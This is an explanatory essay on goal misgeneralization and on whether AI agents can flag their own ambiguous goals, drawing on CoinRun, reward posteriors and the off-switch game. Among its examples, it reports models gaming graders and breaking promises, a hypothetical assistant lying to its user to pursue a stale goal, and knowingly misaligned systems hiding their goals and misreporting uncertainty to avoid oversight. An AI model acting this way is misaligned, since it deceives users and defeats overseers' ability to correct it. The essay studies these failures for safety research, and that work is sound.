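# Whether an AI agent can detect ambiguity in its own learned goal

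## What it means for a learned goal to be ambiguous

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, the designers attach a number, called the reward, to what happens there, and training adjusts the agent until it collects more reward. The result is a policy, a learned function that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Because no one writes a goal into the agent, observers attribute one to it afterwards based on how it behaves. That goal can differ from the one the designers wanted, even if they rewarded the right thing throughout training. This can happen whenever two goals would have earned the same reward in every training situation.

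### CoinRun

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test whether agents can cope with levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left of a level and a coin lies at the far right, with obstacles and monsters in between. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on this game and then put the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents could still get through the levels skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, and the agents' behaviour after the coin was moved fitted "go right".

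The claim that the agent ignored the coin needs some care, because a coin placed at random often lies on the agent's path anyway. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment on 50,000 test levels, and their agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, picked it up in 55.50%. They attribute the difference to the trained agent's better survival skills, and they show it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues found that their own agent missed the coin less often than a policy to which the coin is invisible would, so the agent may have a weak tendency to move towards the coin.

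"Go right" is only one guess at what the agent learned. In training the coin always sat next to a wall, so "go to the wall" would have fitted just as well. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. Yet the agent's critic, the part of the trained system that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different proxy goals, which are unintended goals that earned the same reward in training.

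The training levels caused the problem. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random position in just 2% of them, the agents became much more likely to go for the coin.

### A formal statement

Armstrong and colleagues give the cleanest version. Let R be the intended reward function and R′ some other one. Let E be the set of training environments and E′ the set of test environments, and write π_R for a policy that does as well as possible by R. A learned policy π misgeneralizes its goal if there is an R′ for which

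- on E: π ≈ π_R′ ≈ π_R
- on E′: π ≈ π_R′, but π_R′ ≉ π_R

In CoinRun, R rewards the agent when it first touches the coin, and R′ rewards it when it first reaches the right-hand end of the level. The change from E to E′ is a distribution shift, which means the situations the agent meets in deployment differ from those in training.

The first line describes the ambiguity and the second describes the harm. A policy that never leaves E can satisfy the first line indefinitely and do no damage. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the ambiguity separately, calling training ambiguous between two objectives if both make exactly the same policies optimal on every training distribution. It then proves a lemma about training methods that may return any policy that is optimal in training. If pursuing the second objective somewhere outside training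 would score very badly by the standard of the first, such a method may return an agent that pursues the second objective there. The lemma assumes that any optimal policy may be returned, but real training methods favour some policies over others. Langosco and colleagues expect them to favour proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that yield reward more often along the way.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) also sorts individual situations, in this case game levels. It calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. Training on such a level can never penalise an agent for pursuing the proxy as well as possible. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy does badly on the intended goal. Both definitions consider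 only policies that are best for the proxy, because an agent that is meant to seek coins doesn't also need to be good at reaching walls.

Their first theorem explains why a few distinguishing levels may not help. If scores run from 0 to 1 and one training level in a hundred is distinguishing, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.01 of its average score. A training run that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can therefore end with that policy. The theorem shows only that this can happen; in CoinRun, making 2% of the levels distinguishing was enough to change the result. Still, the wrong goal can survive even when the training evidence is not perfectly ambiguous.

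To decide whether a policy should be described as having a goal at all, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path an agent takes. Either the agent is pursuing a reward function, or it is a "device", a fixed rule that maps situations to moves and has no aim. They call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the agent gets low reward and the goal-directed explanation fits its path better. In a grid world small enough to do the calculation, a policy that reliably walked to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that had lost its way had a probability of 0.07. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

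*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) gives a looser definition that covers any learning system. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view the model as pursuing that goal well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model has the capabilities to achieve the intended goal in a new setting, but its behaviour there is consistent with some other goal instead. A model has a capability, roughly, if a little tuning or prompting would bring it out. Several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour, and the model need not represent any of them internally.

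That last clause is a problem for an agent that is supposed to check its own goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) contrasts two designs. Some agents plan with a separate learned model of reward, which an engineer can at least locate. Others are single networks whose goals, if they have any, are implicit in their weights and activations. The CoinRun agents are closer to the second design because they have no separate reward model to consult.

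### Wrong rewards and lost skills

Goal ambiguity is easy to confuse with reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization. In reward misspecification, the designers reward the wrong thing. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent exploiting a bad reward function scores highly on it, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on a correct one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both failures can occur in the same system.

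The other related problem is loss of skill, where the agent gets stuck or acts ineffectively in the new setting. Better learning usually fixes this, but it may not fix a wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues explain why using an agent that plans with one model of how the world changes and another of what is rewarding. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong outcome.

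### Three uses of the word "ambiguous"

A learned goal is ambiguous when the training evidence fits two or more goals that call for different actions in some situations. This also happens outside games. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language model that was trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A and learned to choose by position.

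*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies a less artificial case. A language model may pursue the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, or it may pursue what its developers want. While the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell these goals apart by watching the model. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents, one on documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task over honesty, and the other on documents implying the reverse. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a run without safety training, broke an explicit promise 87% of the time after training on the first set of documents and 9% after the second. For an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%. Behaviour that had looked like honesty depended, at least in part, on what the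 model believed the grader rewarded.

People also call a policy ambiguous when it divides its behaviour between goals. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. Three measures of distance in the maze predicted which one it would go to with 82.4% accuracy, against 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The network's choices were therefore fairly regular, but they give no evidence that it detected a conflict between the two goals.

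An agent can have orderly preferences about choices that its training left open. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained over a hundred agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, then put each agent in mazes with two objects that it had never had to choose between in training. A single score per object, fitted on some of the pairings, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others. An observer who inferred from this consistency that the training evidence was unambiguous would have been wrong, and an agent that judged itself in the same way would presumably make the same mistake.

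The third use concerns instructions. A user's request can be vague, and a good assistant asks what the user meant. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes a computer-use agent that had to share notes with someone who, according to the instruction, was only slightly familiar with the notes or the user. The agent left the default "Full Access" setting in place and sent the notes. It could read the ambiguous instruction, whereas goal ambiguity lies in a training history that is over and that the agent may have access to only through the policy it produced. Skill at spotting vague requests is therefore weak evidence that an agent can notice when its own training evidence fitted several goals.

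### What would count as detection

Detecting ambiguity requires a signal that is high in distinguishing situations and low in others. Novelty is a poor substitute for that signal. In CoinRun, a level with unfamiliar scenery and the coin at the end is new but harmless. A level with familiar scenery and the coin halfway along is a distinguishing situation, even though moving the coin changes only a few pixels. An out-of-distribution detector, which scores how unlike the training data an input is, could easily give the harmless level the higher score.

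Asking indiscriminately is no better, since asking for help can evidently be a proxy goal too. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples of sums with two unknown variables, in which it was supposed to ask for the values before answering. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, it still asked a question, "What's 6?" They describe its learned goal as querying the user at least once.

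The signal also has to come before the wrong act. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a CoinRun agent's internal state was used to trigger requests for help, but the requests tended to come after the mistake. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar fault in language-model agents facing flawed tasks, such as an agent that cancels a flight and only then notices that the rebooking instructions contradict each other. Its scoring method would also suit goal ambiguity. Each test pairs two nearly identical tasks, one in which the agent should act and one in which it should refuse or ask. The agent earns credit only for getting both right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models scored 59.5%, though the benchmark tests flawed tasks rather than misgeneralized goals.

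Finally, the signal has to change what the agent does. The agent might ask a mentor (a supervisor who supplies the right action or takes over), defer the decision, or choose an action that is acceptable under every goal that remains possible. An agent can have the relevant information and still fail to act on it. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to follow a guide through a series of coloured spheres. When they swapped in a guide that took the wrong route, the agent kept following, even though its observations included its own negative rewards.

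Researchers disagree about whether any signal can meet this standard, and about where to look for one:

- No signal from inside the agent can be trusted, because it would come from the same learned model whose goal may be wrong.
- Designers should give the agent an explicit reward posterior, a probability distribution over candidate reward functions, so that it can ask when the candidates recommend different actions.
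- An ordinary policy can learn when to ask, provided that training includes enough occasions on which asking was the right thing to do.
- Designers should train separate models that fit the same data but disagree elsewhere, and treat their disagreement as the alarm.
- Overseers should look for the wrong goal themselves, with methods that do not rely on the agent to report it.

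## The case that an agent cannot flag its own wrong goal

An agent's doubts come out of the same training as its goal. Set out in steps, the objection runs:

1. Many functions fit the training evidence, and training selects one of them.
2. Any uncertainty signal the agent gives is a calculation on that one function, either on its outputs or on its internal state.
3. Nothing in training rewards the function for keeping track of the goals it does not pursue.
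4. So in a distinguishing situation the signal measures doubt about how to reach the proxy goal, and not doubt about whether the proxy is the right goal.

Shah and colleagues illustrate the first step with a program much simpler than a neural network. A flight-booking assistant scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, number of stops and whether it flies at night. It searches for weights that reproduce the past choices of a user, Alice. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three features, stops most. But the weights 1, −5 and 2 reproduce her choices equally well, because in both training examples she took the only non-stop flight. An assistant that finds those weights will book as though Alice liked expensive night flights. In a neural network, which of the fitting functions is learned depends on quirks of the training method and on chance, such as the random starting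 values.

The same example shows why the assistant would not flag its wrong goal. Suppose it has to choose between two non-stop flights, a daytime one with a cost of 4 and a night one with a cost of 8. Its weights give them scores of 4 and 10, so it picks the night flight by a margin of 6. Alice's weights give them scores of −4 and −11, so she prefers the daytime flight by a margin of 7. The obvious measure of the assistant's confidence is its own margin, which is wide here.

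### Doubt about actions and doubt about goals

Policies usually output a probability for each action, and the simplest uncertainty signals are summaries of those probabilities. Take a CoinRun agent that has learned to go right. It stands under a ledge with the coin on top, so the intended action is to jump. For simplicity, give it four actions. It assigns 0.97 to "right" and 0.01 each to "jump", "left" and "stand still". Entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, comes to

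H = −Σ p log₂ p = −(0.97 log₂ 0.97 + 3 × 0.01 log₂ 0.01) ≈ 0.24 bits

Entropy over four actions ranges from 0 to 2 bits, so this agent is close to certain. If its designers had programmed it to ask for help whenever its top probability fell below 0.9, it would not ask.

An equally skilled agent that learned the intended goal assigns 0.97 to "jump" in the same spot and 0.01 to each of the other actions, so its entropy is also 0.24 bits. Entropy depends on how concentrated the probabilities are, not on which action gets most of them, so it cannot distinguish the agent with the right goal from the agent with the wrong one. High entropy is also poor evidence of an ambiguous goal. An agent with two equally good ways past a monster might give each 0.5, for an entropy of 1 bit, in a level where every candidate goal favors the same behavior.

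To express doubt about the goal, an agent would have to retain more than one. Suppose it gave equal weight to "go right" and "get the coin", and averaged the two policies above. Under the ledge it would assign 0.49 to "right", 0.49 to "jump" and 0.01 to each of the others. The entropy of that mixture splits into two parts:

H(mixture) = average entropy of the policies + disagreement between them
1.14 bits ≈ 0.24 bits + 0.90 bits

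The first part measures doubt about which action to take once the goal is fixed, and the second, the disagreement between policies, measures doubt about the goal. If the coin moves to its usual place at the right-hand end, both policies assign 0.97 to "right" and the disagreement falls to zero. The disagreement is therefore high when the situation distinguishes the goals and low when it doesn't, as a detector's signal should be. An agent with a single policy has nothing to average, so its disagreement is zero in every level.

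A planning agent can also doubt what it is able to do, which is easy to mistake for doubt about its goal. The agent that Ngo and colleagues discuss, for example, might be unsure whether it can clear a gap. More experience of jumping would remove that doubt without settling whether its goal is the coin or the wall.

Even if the objection is right, a go-right agent may hesitate near a misplaced coin because the unfamiliar picture disturbs its network. A threshold on its probabilities would then trigger a request for help. But the hesitation would come from the novelty of the scene, and an agent competent enough to handle new scenes smoothly would not hesitate.

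### Whether training ever rewards doubt

The third step is the least obvious, since a network could in principle learn to represent its own uncertainty. The closest thing to a proof that it won't comes from supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real randomness, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more information could reduce. Goal ambiguity is epistemic, because the designers could resolve it by clarifying which goal they meant.

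Some models output a spread of belief over what the true probability might be, and learn by minimising their average loss across that spread. Suppose such a model is estimating how often a bent coin lands heads, and it divides its belief evenly between 0.5 and 1. Under squared error, its loss is 0.125 if the next toss is heads and 0.625 if it is tails. If it instead put all its belief on the average, 0.75, its loss would be 0.0625 or 0.5625. Dividing its belief therefore adds 0.0625 to the loss whichever way the coin lands, so training pushes the model to report complete certainty regardless of how many tosses it has seen.

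Changing the loss function seems unlikely to fix this. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) reports the more general result that no loss function seems to reward such a model for representing its own ignorance faithfully, the way ordinary loss functions reward accurate probabilities.

These results support the third step only by analogy. They concern models that predict labels, not policies that act for reward, and only one way of estimating uncertainty. The 2022 paper also describes a learner that avoids collapsing onto one answer by starting from an explicit prior and updating it by Bayes' rule, although its uncertainty estimate then depends partly on the choice of prior.

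### The agent that followed the wrong guide

In CoinRun's test levels, the agent gets little sign that anything has gone wrong until it has passed the coin. The DeepMind agent that followed its guide through coloured spheres had easier conditions, because it received evidence as it went along, but it still failed.

*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that moves through a hilly three-dimensional world and has to enter spheres in a cyclic order. The order is drawn at random for each episode, and the agent is not told what it is. The first sphere always earns +1. After that, the correct next sphere earns +1 and a wrong one earns -1. The reverse order earns the same rewards, so with five spheres a random guess has a 1 in 12 chance of being right. During training, a scripted partner that knew the order was present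 part of the time. The agent received no reward for following this partner, but its designers also trained it to predict where the partner was. It learned to follow the partner, memorise the route and repeat it alone.

The misleading guide that Shah and colleagues swapped in was an "anti-expert", a partner that always went to an incorrect next sphere. They ran the agent with each type of partner on 100 random seeds, in worlds with five spheres and many obstacles. The agent skilfully followed the anti-expert from one penalty to the next and scored far worse than a policy that moved at random, which, like doing nothing, would usually have earned 0 or 1. The rewards it observed gave it evidence of the problem, but it did not use that evidence. Nobody had designed the agent to fail. According to *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post about the same experiments, this case "involved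 no coaxing at all".

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), by the agent's creators, had already reported the same habit. The agent kept following a partner that began correctly but went wrong halfway through an episode. When a partner showed a wrong route and then left, the agent kept repeating it alone. The paper also describes a neuron that fired whenever the agent was inside a sphere, whatever reward it received there. A single neuron can't show that the network ignored reward, since other neurons may have registered it. The experiments recorded what the agent did and leave open whether some internal signal changed as the penalties accumulated.

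Bhoopchand and colleagues call the failure unsurprising because the agent had encountered only near-perfect experts. They propose training it with a variety of partners, including some who are clumsy and some who have different objectives, so that it learns whom to copy and when to explore on its own.

One of their own results makes this plausible. They trained a related agent in a small, empty world with four spheres. It first learned to follow the partner and then to remember the route, but with further training it stopped needing the partner. It tried the spheres in different orders, found the order that earned reward, and then followed it more efficiently than the partner did. The agent that later followed the anti-expert had a different training schedule, which made its worlds harder whenever it was learning well from the partner and so kept them at a difficulty where copying was useful.

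Training can reward a network for keeping several hypotheses open and testing them against reward. However, the hypotheses in that experiment were about the order of the spheres, which changed in every episode. Partners in training never visited the spheres in the wrong order, so "follow the partner" and "visit the spheres in the right order" never conflicted. The result shows that a network can learn to test hypotheses about features that varied in training, but it is much weaker evidence that a network will do so for features that stayed fixed, which are the source of goal ambiguity.

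### An agent that knows its goal is not the intended one

Everything so far concerns an "unknowingly misaligned" AI, one that doesn't know its goal differs from the intended one. A more capable agent might know this, and the objection would then take a different form.

Shah and colleagues imagine two highly knowledgeable systems, one that performs its task as the designers intended and another that pursues an undesired goal and knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly. They act identically in training, even when the reward is flawless, so the designers can't tell from the training record which one they have. The second system needs what Ngo and colleagues call situational awareness, the ability to use facts about itself and its circumstances, such as which behaviour its supervisors are looking for.

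Such an agent judges asking for help by its consequences, as it would any other action. If a CoinRun agent pursues the wall and a mentor would fetch the coin, asking for help would keep the agent from its goal. The better the agent understands what the mentor wants, the more certain it is that asking would be a mistake. This is the opposite of the usual hope that a smarter agent will be better at noticing when it should check.

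Shah and colleagues also describe a more mundane case, a hypothetical scheduling assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book Alice's meetings in restaurants. When the pandemic comes, the assistant knows that she would rather meet by video, but it tries to talk her out of it by falsely telling her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. It has no uncertainty to report, because it knows what she wants and pursues something else.

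In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda for agents that ask for help in unfamiliar situations, Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent would probably "strategically misreport uncertainty and avoid asking for help". Plaut replies that asking for help is meant to be part of the training that aligns an agent, which may continue after deployment, and not a way to catch finished agents that have gone wrong. Designers should build an agent that is uncertain what its true objective is, because that agent has a reason to ask.

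This reply seems correct but incomplete. An agent that is trying to do what its designers want, and is unsure what that is, gains from asking them, whereas asking would only hinder an agent with a fixed proxy goal. But training would have to produce the uncertain agent, and the first form of the objection applies there, because ordinary training selects one function and gives the agent no reason to stay uncertain about its goal.

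Plaut proves a theorem about an agent that can ask a mentor what to do in environments where some mistakes are permanent. The theorem bounds how much less reward the agent earns than the mentor and how many times it asks. Both grow more slowly than time, so the agent comes to perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. The proof assumes that lessons from one state carry over to similar states, and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic. More importantly for this dispute, the agent asks because its designers wrote a rule telling it to ask in unfamiliar states, and no learned goal can override that rule. The theorem shows that asking can work when the rule is trustworthy, but it doesn't show how to get a trustworthy rule out of training.

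### Where the argument can be resisted

The argument depends most on its third premise, that training does not reward the agent for tracking rejected goals. The agent's goal and any warning about it come from the same network, but that alone doesn't rule out a useful warning, since people doubt their own judgement with the same brain that formed it. If training rewarded the network for representing alternatives to its goal, a signal calculated from that network could warn that the goal might be wrong. Advocates of learning when to ask reject the third premise because designers can choose training that rewards doubt.

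The best answer to these objections is to apply the first premise again. A learned rule for asking is also just one of many rules that fit the training evidence, and it can be the wrong one. For example, Gopher asked "What's 6?" even though it had been prompted to answer once all the variables were known. Whether varied enough training can overcome this is an empirical question that the argument can't settle.

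The first premise describes ordinary training well, although selecting one function is not quite the same as selecting one goal. The CoinRun agent's critic and the part that chose its actions had learned different proxies, so a single trained system may contain some of the disagreement that is missing according to the objection. Designers who give an agent an explicit reward posterior reject this premise, because their agent keeps the candidate goals that ordinary training would discard. Shah and colleagues similarly suggest representing all the functions that do well on the training data and deferring to humans when those functions disagree. They see two drawbacks besides the computation required. An agent that acts only when all the functions agree may be too cautious to be useful, and one that averages over them depends heavily on the prior.

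The second premise is close to true by definition for a single policy. It does not apply to methods that train separate models to disagree, because these take their signal from comparing several functions. That comparison can be informative even if every function has an unsuitable goal.

The argument does not rule out detection by overseers, who can look for the wrong goal without relying on the agent to report it. Shah and colleagues point out that a model has no reason to deceive anyone unless it "knows" that its behaviour is not what people intended, and that tools that examine its internal computation might reveal this knowledge. They add that a model might learn to deceive the tools as well.

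The premises show only that a confidence measure is unreliable when it comes from a single policy whose training was ambiguous and never rewarded doubt about its goal. They don't show that no signal could work. That would be true only if the ambiguity left no trace anywhere, but in CoinRun anyone who looks through the training levels can easily see that the coin was always at the right-hand end. Detecting ambiguity also requires less than working out the right goal. Plaut's example is a coffee-making robot that trained only on uncluttered worktops and now finds a vase in its way. It can't learn from its training whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral, but it would only need to recognise that the question is open.

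*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post presenting a paper on imitation learning, describes a related theoretical result. The learner keeps several plausible models of the person it imitates and asks for help when those models disagree about the probabilities. This limits the harm from a model with a hidden aim of its own. The post warns that such models may still be hard to eliminate in practice, and ordinary neural networks have no comparable guarantee.

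Any method of this kind also needs the intended goal to be among the candidates. It may not be, because a network trained only on levels with the coin beside the wall may have no separate representation of the coin. If every candidate then implies going right, the candidates will show no disagreement in the levels where it matters most.

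## The case for agents that keep explicit probabilities over reward functions

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues including Dylan Hadfield-Menell propose agents that keep a probability distribution over possible reward functions instead of settling on a single goal during training. The agents update this distribution as evidence arrives, and they treat even the reward function their designers wrote down as only evidence about what the designers want.

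### From a stated reward to a posterior

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a method. A designer, Alice, writes a reward function for a robot with certain training environments in mind. The method assumes that she probably chose a function that leads to good behaviour in those environments, but it assumes nothing about environments she never considered.

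The reward for a path is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. Let v be the weights Alice stated, w a candidate for the weights she really has in mind, and M the training environment. Let φ(v) be the average features of the paths the robot takes in M when it plans with v. If w is right, then stating v earns Alice w·φ(v), and the method supposes that she is more likely to state weights that earn her more:

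P(v | w, M) = exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

Here β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward she might have stated, so that the probabilities sum to one. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

Computing Z(w) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every reward Alice might have stated, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it.

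CoinRun illustrates the formula with two features, touching the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level. In the training levels, a successful run has both features and a failed run has neither. Suppose that β is 1 and that the designers chose between two rewards, one that leads to success and one that leads to failure, and stated the first. The probability of that choice was e/(e + 1), or 0.73, if they care about the coin, and the same if they care about the end of the level. It was 0.27 if they want the agent to avoid the coin. Starting from equal probabilities, the posterior is 0.42 for the coin, 0.42 for the end and 0.16 for avoiding the coin. A higher β would lower the last figure, but the first two would stay equal. When the coin is moved away from the end, the two most probable goals require different actions, so the agent has a reason to ask.

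This is a slightly odd use of the method, because an agent that planned with CoinRun's stated reward would have fetched the coin. Inverse reward design is meant for agents that plan with a reward function, and for rewards that turn out to be wrong in new environments.

### Acting on the posterior

An agent with a posterior over reward functions is not necessarily cautious, because if it maximises expected reward, it behaves exactly as if the average of the candidates were certainly correct. Suppose a robot has never encountered lava and considers weights of −10, 0 and +10 for it equally likely. The average is 0, so the robot will drive through lava whenever that route is shorter.

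Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore plan for the worst case. They sample weights from the posterior and give each cell on a path the lowest score that any of the sampled weights give it. With lava scored at −10, the robot goes round it. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent knows the reward of every tile in a small grid except one. When the agent planned with the posterior mean, it valued crossing the unknown tile at 8.0 and going round at 5.2, so it crossed. When it subtracted two standard deviations from the mean, the value of crossing fell to 2.7, so it went round.

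Worst-case planning also depends on which reference point is given a reward of zero. If the designers measure all features relative to one option, that option scores zero under every candidate reward function, and the agent will choose it unless another option is better under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results with the average features of the training environment. When uncertain, an agent with this reference point tends to reproduce what was normal in training.

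### Lavaland

*Inverse Reward Design* tested its method in Lavaland, a grid world in which a robot should reach a target quickly while keeping off grass and out of lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The paper compared the share of test runs in which a robot using the method entered a lava cell with the share for a robot that took the stated reward literally.

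In two of the four conditions, the robot had ready-made features for terrain. One of these conditions included a feature for lava. Training contained no lava, so φ(v) has a zero in the lava position for every reward Alice could have stated. The lava weight therefore drops out of the formula, and the robot stays exactly as unsure about lava as it was at the start. In the other condition, two sensors each reported the terrain and always agreed in training, but in the test one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The robot using inverse reward design entered lava less often than the literal robot in both conditions, and in the two-sensor condition it headed for targets on which both sensors agreed.

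The other two conditions were harder because the robot had no lava feature. Each cell produced 50 numbers, drawn from a distribution that depended on the cell's terrain. The designer's reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one condition, the designer fitted this reward directly to the 50 numbers, using 1,000 examples of the safe terrains. The results were close to those with ready-made features, because many of the reward functions that fit the safe terrains equally well would have penalised lava.

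In the last condition, the designer trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and then attached the reward to the labels. Both robots did worse. The classifier had a fair chance of mistaking at least one lava cell for the target, and such cells attracted the literal robot. The inference also became harder because it had to work from behaviour planned on the labels. The quality of a posterior over rewards is limited by the features it uses, and a classifier with three labels discards much of what makes lava look different.

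These experiments show that an explicit posterior can prevent a disaster the designer forgot about, but they are weaker evidence that it detects ambiguity rather than novelty. Lava was new to the robot, so an out-of-distribution detector might have caught it too. The two-sensor condition resembles CoinRun more closely, since each sensor's reading was familiar and only the combination was new. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also concede that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava, and they expected the solution to be asking the designer.

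### Asking the designer

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) added a way for the assistant to question the user. In its version of the flight-booking problem, Alice's choice among the training flights reveals only that she likes the non-stop flight best. To find out about night flights, the assistant has to ask her to compare flights she would normally reject. It offers her two reward functions that ignore stops. One would lead it to book a $6 night flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. When she picks the second, the assistant infers that she would pay at least $2 to avoid flying at night.

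The method chooses the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = entropy of the predicted answer − average entropy of the answer under each candidate

This applies the disagreement measure from the earlier CoinRun calculation to answers instead of actions. A question scores highly if each candidate predicts a clear answer and the predictions differ.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this on choices among 100 flights with 20 features each and on navigation in a 10 × 10 grid, usually with a million candidate rewards. After as few as five answers, small questions led to better performance in new environments than plain inverse reward design, even when the questions were chosen at random. Choosing the questions by information gain improved the results further and often identified the true reward completely. However, a program simulated Alice's answers, with mistakes at exactly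 the rate the method assumed, and real people's mistakes would match that assumption less closely.

The questions also can't reveal what a person thinks of features that are missing from training. If Alice only compares behaviour in a world without lava, her answers will not show what she thinks of lava. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, addresses this by continuing the questions during deployment, and presents the method as a partial answer to goal misgeneralization. The agent collects the new environments it meets into batches, asks about each one, and updates a posterior that it carries forward to the next batch, planning cautiously in the meantime. In a 12 × 12 grid world, it adapted quickly to features it had never seen. However, someone has to repeatedly answer a question for every environment in the batch.

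Experiments with people provide some evidence that a posterior over reward functions can combine partial instructions. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), participants wrote a separate reward for each training environment, and the method treated each one as evidence about a common true reward. This took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments and led to 69.8% less regret (reward lost relative to the best possible plan). But the agent planned with the posterior mean, so the lower regret came from a better estimate of the reward, not from the agent detecting its own uncertainty.

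### Why an uncertain agent would let itself be stopped

These methods are based on assistance games, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot does best by finding out what the human wants, so it has a reason to ask questions and watch what the human does. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this framework to assistants built on language models. The method describes the user's possible intentions in ordinary language and penalizes making the user read questions, write answers or receive the wrong help. It represents uncertainty about what the user wants, but not about what training may have led the underlying language model to pursue.

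*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the simplest assistance game. A robot is considering an action worth U to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. A perfectly informed and rational human allows the action only if U is positive. By the robot's own estimate, waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

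Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability p and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth p − 10(1 − p) on average. Deferring is worth p, because the human allows the good case and stops the bad one. The gain from deferring is the smaller of p and 10(1 − p):

| Probability the action is good | Act at once | Stop | Defer | Gain over the better of acting and stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
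| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.999 | 0.989 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.01 |

If each question takes up 0.05 worth of the human's time and attention, the robot should ask at 0.99 but not at 0.999. The threshold is 0.995, where the gain from asking equals the value of that time and attention.

The robot estimates these probabilities itself, and its estimates can be wrong. If it assigns a probability of 0.999 when the evidence supports only 0.9, it will act at once for an average payoff of −0.10, although asking would have averaged 0.85 after subtracting the penalty for asking. It cannot detect this mistake from its own calculation. The argument gives a robot with well-founded doubts a reason to voice them, but doesn't explain how the robot would come to have them.

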